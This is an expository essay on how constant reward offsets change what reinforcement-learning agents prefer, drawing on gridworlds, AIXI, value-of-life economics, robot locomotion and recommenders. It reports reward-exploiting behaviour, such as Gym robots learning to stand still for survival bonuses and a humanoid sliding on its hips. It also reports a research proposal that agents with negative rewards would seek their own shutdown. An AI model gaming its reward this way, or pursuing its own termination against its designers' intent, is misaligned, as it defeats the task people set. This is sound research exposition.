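The standard value of −0.04 lies between two of these ranges. At this value, the agent prefers a longer, safer route to +1 but still accepts a small risk in some squares. The book mentions six other optimal policies for values of R outside the four ranges.

Adding c to the standard reward gives R = −0.04 + c, so adding 0.05 is enough to turn an agent that heads for the +1 exit into one that never leaves. If we also added c to the exit rewards, every episode that ends would gain one more c, which wouldn't change how policies that are sure to end compare with one another.

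The switching formula explains the boundary at −0.0221. An agent in the bottom right corner, just below the −1 exit, may slip up into that exit if it tries to move left. Of the attempts that take it out of the corner, eight in nine go left and one in nine goes up. The agent can avoid this by pushing down against the bottom wall. It then stays put nine times out of ten and slips left once, so it needs ten attempts on average to get out.

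After moving left, an agent following the no-risk policy always reaches the +1 exit, taking 10.31 more steps on average.

| Action in the corner | Average exit reward | Average steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push against the wall | 1 | 20.31 |
| Move left | 0.78 | 10.28 |

The formula gives a switching point of (0.78 − 1)/(20.31 − 10.28), which is −0.0221 with unrounded inputs and matches the book. If the penalty per step is smaller than 0.0221, avoiding the −1 exit is worth ten extra steps.

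The lowest boundary involves the square to the left of the −1 exit. If the agent heads for that exit, it receives an average exit reward of −0.82 and takes 1.38 steps on average. If it heads for the +1 exit, the averages are 0.75 and 2.33 steps. The two choices are therefore equally good when R is about −1.65, slightly lower than the book's boundary of −1.6284. In lecture notes on the same grid, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) has the agent turn towards +1 from this square whenever R is below −1.6284, but by this calculation that is correct only down to −1.65. At R = −2, heading for the −1 exit is worth about −3.57 and heading for the +1 exit about −3.90.

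### When the constant is harmless

Adding a constant doesn't affect the ranking if all policies have the same D. The simplest case is a task in which every episode has the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes giving all tasks a fixed length as common practice in research that learns rewards from human preferences. A time limit alone is not enough if the agent can finish sooner, as it can in the four-option task, which has a limit of 100 steps.

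Adding a constant also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when episodes vary in length, as long as the agent can't affect when they end. Suppose a power cut ends the episode with probability 10% after each step, whatever the agent does. Every policy then lasts 10 steps on average, so adding c raises every policy's undiscounted value by 10c. The constant can still change how the agent would rank lotteries over trajectories, because trajectories of different lengths gain different amounts.

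Adding a constant only on the first step of each episode also leaves the agent's preferences over policies unchanged. A bonus on the last step leaves them unchanged if there is no discounting and every policy is sure to finish. With discounting, the bonus is worth more the sooner the agent finishes, so it favours short episodes.

With γ below 1, we can also keep adding c after the episode ends, so that every trajectory's return increases by c/(1 − γ), as in a task that never ends. A later section describes how to do this.

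Adding a constant can also be harmless when the durations differ but are tied to the returns. In the episodic version of pole balancing, the agent gets +1 for each step until the pole falls, so J and D are equal. Adding 5 to each reward multiplies every return by 6, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Subtracting 2 turns every +1 into −1, so the agent should now drop the pole as quickly as possible. Any constant above −1 preserves the ranking.

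If the agent can randomise between policies at the start, von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness theorem covers all these cases. The new values aJ + cD rank the policies as J does only if they are a positive affine transformation of J. For a nonzero c, this means that D = kJ + m for some constants k and m, with a + ck greater than zero. Equal durations correspond to k = 0, and pole balancing to k = 1 and m = 0. In the four-option task, no k and m fit, because quitting and wandering have the same return but different durations.

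### Discounting already favours early success

Even without an added constant, discounting can make the length of an episode matter. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) trains agents that each have a goal, such as reaching a target without a collision. An agent gets 1 at the end of the episode if it has met its goal and 0 otherwise, so without discounting its expected return is its probability of success.

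If all episodes have the same length, discounting multiplies every success by the same factor, and the agent still prefers the policy with the highest probability of success. If success ends the episode early, an earlier success is worth more. Suppose γ is 0.99 and one policy succeeds 90% of the time, with its reward coming after a delay of 50 steps. Its value is 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54. Another policy succeeds only 80% of the time but after a delay of 10 steps, so its value is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. The agent therefore prefers the less reliable policy.

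Adalat and colleagues show how close γ must be to 1 to keep this effect small. If episodes last at most H steps and γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), the discounted value is at most ξ below the probability of success. For example, to keep the difference within 0.05 in episodes of up to 100 steps, γ must be at least about 0.9995. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect.

A positive constant works against this preference for speed. Suppose an agent could finish now and receive a reward of M, but waits one step. The delay costs it M(1 − γ), and it collects one more c, which is worth γc because it comes a step later. Waiting pays if

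c > M(1 − γ)/γ.

With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.0101. Any larger constant makes the agent put off success for as long as it can.

For penalties, discounting has the opposite effect. In another of Sutton and Barto's exercises, an episodic task with discounting, the pole-balancing agent receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 before that. The later the pole falls, the more the penalty is discounted, so the agent does best by making the episode last as long as possible.

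### A proof that leaves out the ending

The terminal state is easy to overlook in a proof. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) train agents with rewards inferred from a few demonstrations. They rescale and shift these rewards in their experiments, and offer a proof that adding a constant never changes the optimal policy as justification.

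The proof uses the Bellman-equation argument for a task that never ends, in which the value of every action rises by c/(1 − γ). This works only if the agent can always continue to collect rewards from the next state. If an action ends the episode, the next state is worth zero both before and after the change, so the action's value rises by only c. With γ = 0.95, the discount factor in two of the paper's robot tasks, the proof would give a rise of 20c. The proof mistakenly shifts the value of the terminal state, which should stay at zero. This is the reverse of the mistake in the ice cream puzzle.

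Puranic and colleagues also cite the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues to support the general claim. Bahrpeyma presents that paper's theorem, including its allowance for positive affine transformations, as a result about discounted continuing tasks.

At least one of the test tasks, the standard benchmark FrozenLake, can end early. An agent crosses a grid of ice, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into a hole. On the usual 4-by-4 map, the goal is six moves from the start and the nearest hole is two moves away. With the game's own reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no discounting, adding c to the reward at each step makes the shortest path to the goal worth 1 + 6c and the shortest path to a hole worth 2c. If we subtract more than 0.25 from each reward, the agent does best by walking into the hole. Puranic and colleagues used inferred rewards instead, and their final agents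 reached the goal every time, so the gap in the proof did not visibly hurt their results.

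## Agents and people for whom death counts as zero

In a maze, the designer can see the terminal state and check its reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent whose model of the world has no terminal state, but which behaves as if there were one with zero reward. Economists have to deal with a similar zero when they estimate how much people would pay to live longer.

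### Missing probability

The agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no computer can run exactly. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each one gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment that needs 10 more bits than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights as it gains experience and acts to maximise its expected reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, other agents can do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights.

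At each step, an environment's program should produce a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. Some programs stop, or run forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise produces nothing. The probabilities of the possible percepts then sum to 0.8. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than 1.

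Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies at that step. A policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

Martin and colleagues compare this with a more familiar way to model death, an absorbing state. For any environment with missing probability, they build a second one that differs only in having an extra "death percept" with reward 0. Its probability at each step is whatever was missing, so the probabilities sum to 1. Once the death percept appears, it repeats forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments.

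In the proof, a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its discount and its probability. The sum for the second environment has the same terms as the sum for the first, plus terms for the death percept, which are all zero. In the example, the expected reward at the next step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 in the first environment and 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 in the second. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of zero, although Martin and colleagues note that this value is "nowhere explicitly represented".

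### From avoiding death to seeking it

Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment. They assume that it always has at least one action with a nonzero value, since otherwise it would have no interesting decision to make. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of exactly zero.

Certain death is worth zero. If all rewards are zero or positive, by assumption at least one action has a positive value, so the agent never chooses certain death. If all rewards are strictly negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

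Rewards for AIXI usually lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward puts them between −1 and 0, so death, which counts as 0, goes from the worst possible outcome to the best, though an agent that could have earned 1 at every step would now earn 0, the same as death. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, compare this to a slot machine. A player should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0 dollars.

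Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it was capable enough, and might do so before it became a threat to people. They call the proposal tentative and note that an agent seeking its own destruction would itself be dangerous.

### Shifting death as well

The result is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, even though subtracting 1 from every reward looks like a harmless change of zero point. An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows why. The environment has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discounts for successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

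Always taking the safe action is worth 1. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on, so its expected return is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

The agent prefers the safe policy. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky policy is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky one. By the formula aJ + cD, the switch happens at c = −1/2.

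The table shows what happens if we deal with the missing probability in two other ways.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe, original | Risky, original | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Death stays at 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Death is shifted too | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −2.33 |
| Probabilities are normalised | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

In the second row, we add an explicit death state and subtract 3 from its reward as well. The risky policy spends 2/3 of the discounted time dead, so it loses a further 2/3 × 3 = 2. Both policies are now worth 3 less than before, so the agent still prefers the safe policy and the theorem holds. The preference reversed in the first row because death kept its old utility, as "nothing" did in the puzzle about vanilla and chocolate.

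In the third row, we normalise the probabilities by dividing each one by their sum. In the earlier example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. With no missing probability, the interaction never ends, and both values again fall by 3 when we subtract 3 from the rewards. But normalising also changes the original problem. The agent now ignores the chance that the risky action will kill it, so it prefers that action even before the shift. And if death is certain, normalising is impossible because the probabilities sum to zero.

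The theorems about seeking and avoiding death apply only when death is certain, so an agent with positive rewards may still take large risks. If the risky action's reward were 4 instead of 2, the risky policy would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept a 50% chance of death at every step.

### Is the missing probability really a chance of death?

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing percepts may simply have failed as a model of the world. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

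They explore a rule that such an agent assumes the worst possible rewards follow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as treating the missing probability as death. In the risky environment, though, the lowest reward is 1. The agent then expects a reward of 1 at every step for which the model makes no prediction, so the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 and beats the safe policy. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the worst reward falls to −2 and the risky policy is worth −5/3, which is still better than −2. The agent's preference stays the same because the worst reward shifts by the same amount as the others.

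Whether a constant affects AIXI depends on how we interpret the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled this. They acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of normalising the probabilities might be better.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of death also changes as it learns. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of death at each step and the other has none. If AIXI survives 20 steps, the odds of the dangerous environment fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1. AIXI then gives that environment a probability of about 11% and estimates its chance of dying at the next step at about 1%. If it is in the dangerous environment, the chance is still 10%. AIXI can never observe its own death, so every observation counts in favour of the safer environment.

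Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI continues to survive, its estimated chance of dying from the actions it takes approaches zero, even if the true chance does not. The agent then gives the hidden zero less weight when it evaluates those actions, but the zero can still matter for actions it has never tried. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. If it always stays, it learns nothing about the jump from surviving, and it may go on believing that jumping is deadly.

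Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave like this. AIXI is uncomputable, and programs that people can build may behave differently. Semimeasures are also unusual, since most reinforcement learning programs use probabilities that sum to 1. But the effect of the constant also appears in ordinary mazes and grids, so it doesn't depend on AIXI being uncomputable.

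### The value of being alive

Economists who study safety and medicine need to compare being alive with being dead. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, starts with a person who survives with probability p. The person's utility is a(c) if alive, where c is consumption, and M if dead. Expected utility is

p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M.

Rosen subtracts M from the utility of both states, so that death is worth 0 and life is worth u(c) = a(c) − M. He notes that we can make such a change only if we make the same one to every state, including death.

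Once death is at zero, the level of utility while alive carries real information. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use it to ask how much of its income a country should spend on health. In their basic model, a person's lifetime utility is x × u(c), where x is life expectancy in years and

u(c) = b + c^(1 − κ)/(1 − κ).

κ determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. With κ = 2, the main choice, the formula becomes u(c) = b − 1/c. The constant b adds the same utility to every year of life, just as a constant offset adds the same reward to every step of an episode.

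Suppose c is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, and a person is choosing between two plans. Under the first, they consume $20,000 a year and live for 40 more years. Under the second, they spend $4,000 of that each year on health care, consume the remaining $16,000, and live for 44 more years.

| b | 40 years at $20,000 | 44 years at $16,000 | Better plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16.5 | More consumption |
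| 1.875 | 55 | 55 | Tie |
| 3 | 100 | 104.5 | Longer life |

If health care didn't affect lifespan and the person lived for 40 years under either plan, the first plan would be better by 40 × (1/1.6 − 1/2) = 5, whatever the value of b. Economists who study saving can therefore usually ignore the constant. In the standard model, this is true even if the date of death is random, as long as the person can't influence it.

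### Putting a price on a year

To express the value of a year of life in money, we divide the utility of the year by the utility of one more unit of consumption. For κ = 2, the result is

bc² − c.

At a consumption of $20,000, c is 2. A year is worth $20,000 if b = 1, $60,000 if b = 2 and $100,000 if b = 3. Rosen's corresponding formula also subtracts the year's consumption, because a person with fixed wealth has to pay for an extra year by consuming less in other years. With b = 3, the formula gives $80,000 before discounting.

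Without the constant, u(c) would be −1/c, which is always negative. Every year of life would be worse than death, so the person would want to die as soon as possible, like the agent with negative rewards. Hall and Jones note that many earlier papers left out the constant, so they had to assume κ below 1 to keep utility positive.

The constant also explains why rich countries might want to spend a larger share of their income on health. A third car adds little to an already comfortable year, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. If b = 3, doubling consumption from $20,000 to $40,000 raises the value of a year from $100,000 to $440,000.

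Data on saving can help estimate κ but not b, so Hall and Jones take b from estimates of what people pay to reduce their risk of death. If 1,000 people would each pay $3,000 to reduce their risk by 1 in 1,000, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Published estimates range from about $2 million to $9 million or more. Hall and Jones set b so that their full model, which includes age and discounting, gives the chosen value for people aged 35 to 39 in 2000.

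| Value of a statistical life | b in the full model |
|---:|---:|
| $3 million | 26.00 |
| $4 million | 34.35 |
| $5 million | 42.70 |

These constants are on a different scale from those in the example with two plans, but they work the same way. Each extra million dollars raises b by 8.35. Hall and Jones's main estimate is $3 million. With $5 million, the best policy in their model would have been to spend 28% of GDP on health in 2000, almost double what the United States actually spent.

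A low constant can make a person seek danger while preferring life to death. Rosen considers a group who agree that survivors will share the wealth of those who die. Suppose everyone has $15,000 and b = 1. Surviving for certain gives a utility of 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. If each person instead takes a 25% risk of death, survivors can consume $20,000, and expected utility is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Each person therefore prefers the gamble, although they would rather be alive with $15,000 than dead. With b = 3, certain survival gives 2.33 and the gamble gives 1.875, so nobody would take it.

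Jones uses the same utility function in a model where research usually raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. Suppose research would raise consumption from $20,000 to $22,000. With b = 1, the research is worth doing if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 8.3%. With b = 3, the limit is about 1.8%, because people have more to lose.

### Values of death that nobody chose

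Economists have also made unintended assumptions about death. *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) examines models of saving that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption between years. In these models, the utility of death is raised to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ measures risk aversion. Researchers usually choose ρ above 1 and set this whole term to zero to simplify the formula. If ρ is 3, the term is 1 divided by the square of the utility of death, which is zero only if that utility is infinite. Setting the term to zero therefore amounts to assuming that death is better than any life.

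The assumption affects the results even though people in these models can't change how long they live. The models don't simply average utilities, so the value of death doesn't cancel as it does in the standard model. Bommier and colleagues build a model in which life is better than death and find that more risk-averse people save less and buy fewer annuities (contracts that pay an income until death). Earlier studies with the hidden assumption had reached different conclusions. In the new model, more risk-averse people reduce the harm of dying early by consuming more while young and leaving money to their heirs.

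Charities and governments face the same problem when they compare saving lives with improving them. Many surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and researchers count one point for one person for one year as one unit of benefit. To value an extra year of life, they also need a neutral point, the rating at which being alive is no better or worse than being dead. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of saving someone who would live another 30 years at a rating of 7. The benefit is (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 units if it is 2.

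Suppose the same money could instead raise the ratings of 100 people by one point for a year. This improvement is worth 100 units wherever the neutral point is, because the neutral point cancels when we subtract one rating from another. Saving the life is therefore the better use of the money if the neutral point is 2, and the worse use if it is 5.

Dupret and Plant found survey estimates of the neutral point ranging from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82. Much of the variation comes from question wording. People give higher numbers when asked where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction than when asked where life stops being worth living. A neutral point of 5 implies that extending the life of anyone with a rating below 5 does harm, while a neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Dupret and Plant recommend that researchers show how their results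 change with the neutral point.

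## What trained agents do under per-step bonuses and penalties

In simulations of walking robots, an episode often ends when the robot falls. Many designers add a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step before the fall. The bonus is a positive constant offset, and the reward after the fall stays at zero.

### Why designers pay a robot to stay upright

An untrained agent can easily get a negative total reward at each step. Suppose a robot gets 0.1 per step for moving and loses 0.3 per step for wasted effort. Falling after 10 steps then gives a return of −2 and staying up for 1,000 steps gives −200, so the robot does best by falling at once. This push towards shorter episodes is called termination bias, and it comes from the negative per-step rewards rather than from the task. Adding a bonus of 0.5 per step changes the two returns to 3 and 300, which makes staying up the better choice.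 *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots with human motion data, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and help keep the total reward positive.

The bonus can create the opposite problem, a survival bias, in which positive per-step rewards, not the task, push the agent towards longer episodes. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a simulated rat learns to run at a target speed in episodes of up to 100 steps. It gets a bonus of 0.2 for each step the episode continues, plus rewards for matching the speed. The paper describes the bonus as discouraging early termination "without shaping behavior". That is true if we compare only gaits that never end an episode early, since each earns the same total bonus of 20.

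The bonus can still change whether a fast gait or a safe one earns more. Suppose a cautious gait earns 0.5 per step from the speed rewards and lasts all 100 steps, while a faster gait earns 0.75 per step but ends in a fall after 70. Without discounting or the bonus, the faster gait earns more in total, 52.5 against 50. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, the cautious gait earns more, 70 against 66.5. A designer who dislikes falls may welcome this change in behaviour.

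A survival bonus discourages falling only if a fall ends the episode. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Batra and colleagues let episodes continue after a simulated humanoid fell. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits, including ones in which the feet rarely touch the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Because the episodes had a fixed length, a constant bonus would have added the same amount to the total reward for walking and for sliding.

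### Robots that learned to stand still

A well-known case of survival bias comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks that was standard in the 2010s. Its walking tasks Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid included a survival bonus. In Humanoid the bonus was 5 per step, so a robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode received 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. It could get slightly more by falling forward at the end.

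In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained robots on these tasks with a deliberately simple method. The policy multiplies the robot's measurements by a table of weights to get its movements. The method nudges the weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs an episode with each version, and moves the weights towards the version with the higher return. With the survival bonuses, it found policies that kept the robot standing still for a thousand steps.

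Walking could earn more than standing still. A robot that walks for 1,000 steps collects the same 5,000 bonus as one that stands, plus the reward for moving forward, and the best linear policies averaged more than 11,500. The bonus therefore doesn't affect the comparison between standing and walking when both last the full episode.

A robot that is just starting to walk usually falls, which ends its bonus early. Suppose a small change to the policy makes the standing robot lean forward, gain 50 for forward movement and fall after 100 steps. With the bonus of 5 per step, its return is 550, far below the 5,000 for standing still, so the search moves back towards standing. Without the bonus, leaning forward gives 50 and standing gives roughly zero, so the search moves towards leaning and can go on to discover how to take a step. Mania and colleagues therefore describe standing still as a likely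 local optimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best overall.

Each of their updates depends on the difference between the returns of the two nudged policies, divided by the standard deviation of the returns in that round. If we multiply every reward by a positive number, the difference and the standard deviation change by the same factor, so the update stays the same. If we instead add c to every reward, the difference in returns changes by c times the difference in episode length. With c = 5, if one policy's robot falls 900 steps sooner than the other's, the difference shifts by 4,500 against that policy.

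Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and put it back when they reported results. They suggested that the benchmark's designers had probably included it to help with policies that choose actions partly at random. Random actions keep a robot moving, so such a policy can't stand still. Without the bonus, the humanoid still didn't always walk naturally. In some runs it hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

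The bonus also distorted comparisons between methods. Researchers often compared methods by how many episodes each needed to reach a target return on Humanoid, and some set the target at 2,500 or 5,280. A robot can reach 2,500 by standing still for half an episode, and 5,280 is only slightly more than the bonus for a full episode. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

These results date from 2018 and come from an unusually simple learning method. Survival bonuses are still used, including in the 2026 work on the rat and on *HuMBLE*, and current methods can train good gaits with them. Robots still sometimes stall, even without an explicit bonus. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot receives a reward of exp(−e²/σ²) for matching a commanded velocity, where e is the error and σ sets the tolerance. When this was the only velocity reward, the robot moved hesitantly and never crossed.

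That formula never gives a negative reward. A robot that stands still with an error of σ gets 0.37 at every step, plus a separate reward for being upright. It therefore collects reward by waiting, while trying to cross may end in a fall. The remedy was an extra reward for any forward speed in a wide band around the command, starting at two-thirds of the commanded speed. A robot that stands still doesn't receive it, so this bonus favours moving over waiting, which a constant bonus could not do.

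### Cancelling a reward for delay

In some tasks, long episodes are themselves harmful. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li et al., 2025) describes rewards for an agent that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. The reward at each step, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood pH and heart rate, that are within a safe range. Time on a ventilator increases the risk of lung injury and infection, but with this reward alone, the agent would get more total reward by keeping a stable patient on the machine.

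They therefore subtract 1, the largest reward the safe ranges can give, at every step. A step with every measurement in range now gives 0, and a step with only the heart rate out of range gives −1/12. With these two terms alone, no step could earn more than zero, so the agent would never lose reward by ending an episode early, even through the patient's death.

A third reward guards against that. It is proportional to the number of ventilator-free days, usually counted over 28 or 30 days. Over 30 days, a patient who comes off the ventilator after 5 days and stays off has 25 ventilator-free days. A patient who dies on the ventilator has none, and one who has to go back on it loses the days after that.

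Yousuf and colleagues considered giving this reward once at the end, but gave it at every step to keep it in balance with the reward for safe ranges. This restores some of the benefit of waiting. Suppose each step is a day, the reward has a weight of 1, every measurement is in range and there is no discounting. The agent receives 5 × 25/30, or about 4.2, for a patient who recovers after 5 days on the ventilator, and 15 × 15/30, or 7.5, for one who recovers after 15 days. If the agent received the reward only once, it would get 0.83 for the first patient and 0.5 for the second, which is the order the doctors want. Discounting weakens the incentive to wait but doesn't necessarily remove it.

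### A recommender that chooses how long to continue

The effect of adding a constant to each step's reward is easiest to see when the agent can choose when to stop. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender to lead a user from familiar items to a target chosen by the platform. To interest a science-fiction fan in comedies, for example, it might suggest *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The recommender chooses which items to suggest and how many, up to 10.

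A separate model, trained on real users' histories, simulates the user and gives each path three scores: how much the path raises the user's predicted interest in the target, how far the target climbs in the user's ranking, and how likely the user is to accept the items along the way. The reward for an item is the path's score after adding that item minus its score just before. Bowling and colleagues used the same construction to split a utility into rewards.

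Hou and colleagues first trained the recommender on one score at a time with a standard policy-gradient method, which makes choices more likely if they led to high rewards. They repeated each experiment five times on two datasets, MovieLens-1M and Amazon-Book. With each of the three scores, paths quickly grew to almost the maximum length, and the recommender came to give nearly the same path to every user. The average reward per item was always positive, so adding another item usually raised the total reward.

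#### How quickly the agent stops stopping

Hou and colleagues analyse a simplified agent that only decides whether to continue. It stops at each step with the same probability p. It reaches the second step with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, so its expected return is

J = μ₁ + μ₂(1 − p) + μ₃(1 − p)² + …,

up to the maximum length, where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards at each step for an agent that gets there. If all of these are positive, J rises as p falls, and learning pushes p down.

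To find the speed, they write p as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the number that the learning method adjusts. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor enters once when the method works out how J depends on θ and again when the change in θ alters p. The rate of change of p is therefore

p²(1 − p)² × (slope of J with respect to p).

If every average reward is at least μ, the slope is −μ or steeper. Once p is below one half, (1 − p)² is at least 1/4, so p falls at a rate of at least μp²/4. Therefore 1/p grows by at least μ/4 per unit of training time, and p shrinks towards zero at least as fast as a constant divided by the training time.

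For example, if μ is 0.4 and p starts at 0.5, 1/p starts at 2 and grows by at least 0.1 per unit of time. After 80 units p is at most 0.1, and after 980 units it is at most 0.01. If every average reward is negative, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that p moves towards 1, and the agent stops after its first step.

The theorem assumes that the average rewards stay fixed while the agent learns and that the agent improves smoothly, without sampling noise. A real recommender also learns which items to choose, which changes those averages. The theorem explains why length can reach an extreme but doesn't predict how many updates a real system will take to get there.

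#### Subtracting a fixed amount from each item

Hou and colleagues then tried to stop the growth with a fixed offset chosen by hand. On Amazon-Book, with predicted interest in the target as the only reward, they divided each item's reward by the standard deviation and applied the offset. They tested six offsets from 0 to −1 and recorded the average path length during the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The printed formula subtracts the offset, so a more negative offset would raise the reward, but the results make sense only if it lowers the reward.

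| Offset per item | Path length |
|---:|---|
| 0 | About 10 |
| −0.6 | Unstable from epoch to epoch |
| −0.8 | About 1 |
| −1.0 | Close to 0 |

We would expect such a sharp change if all items were worth about the same on average. If each one adds μ and the offset is c, a path of L items is worth (μ + c)L. The best length is 10 if μ + c is positive and 0 if it is negative. Length makes no difference only when c = −μ. A medium length can be best only if later items add less than earlier ones, so that the agent gains from the first few and loses from the rest. The results suggest that an average item in this experiment was worth roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations.

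When Hou and colleagues instead subtracted the average reward from the first epoch, paths settled at 3 to 4 items. They note that tuning an offset by hand would be even harder with several rewards at once.

#### Was the long path a mistake?

Subtracting the average reward from each item's reward can change which path is best, as the formula aJ + cD shows. If long paths raise the user's interest more, a recommender that produces them is correctly maximizing its reward. Hou and colleagues accept that the best possible paths may well be long, and they attribute the harm to how the agent learns. Early in training, the paths that the agent samples differ much more in length than in quality, so the agent can raise its reward quickly by adding items. It then settles on long, mediocre paths before it has learned to choose items well.

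Their evidence comes from training the full system with and without this centering, and then evaluating both versions on the original scores.

| Dataset | Centering | Acceptance of items | Gain in interest | Gain in rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MovieLens-1M | No | 0.973 | 1.24 | 650 |
| MovieLens-1M | Yes | 0.854 | 2.85 | 728 |
| Steam | No | 0.943 | 0.32 | 198 |
| Steam | Yes | 0.563 | 1.12 | 340 |
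| Amazon-Book | No | 0.836 | 1.88 | 1,002 |
| Amazon-Book | Yes | 0.857 | 2.98 | 1,383 |

On Amazon-Book, the version with centering did better on all three original scores, which supports the argument that the constant had hindered learning. On MovieLens-1M and Steam, it did better on interest and rank but worse on acceptance. Those results could partly reflect a different balance between the rewards, because when the system uses several rewards, the centering step also divides each one by its standard deviation. Rescaling the parts of an objective separately can change the best policy.

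The learning method can also push length to an extreme, even when the rewards stay the same. Hou and colleagues showed this by training the recommender on MovieLens-1M with five methods and the same centered rewards.

| Method | Length after 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs | Gain in interest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| GRPO | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.48 |
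| A2C | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 1.70 |
| Reward-to-go | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.38 |
| ProRL | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.85 |

REINFORCE and GRPO both score every choice in a path by the whole path's reward, including rewards that came before the choice. GRPO also subtracts the average reward of other paths for the same user. Reward-to-go counts only rewards that come after each choice, and ProRL compares that amount with the average for other paths at the same position. Hou and colleagues attribute the differences in length to noise in the updates. Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because GRPO's paths stayed at the maximum length even though its updates were much less noisy than REINFORCE's.

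### Rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem step by step also controls how many steps it writes. Some developers train such models with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. The number of steps then depends heavily on how the training method combines the scores.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems, with eight attempts at each problem in every round. Their process reward model scores a step positively if it looks correct and negatively if it looks wrong. When they added up these scores, as in an ordinary return, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

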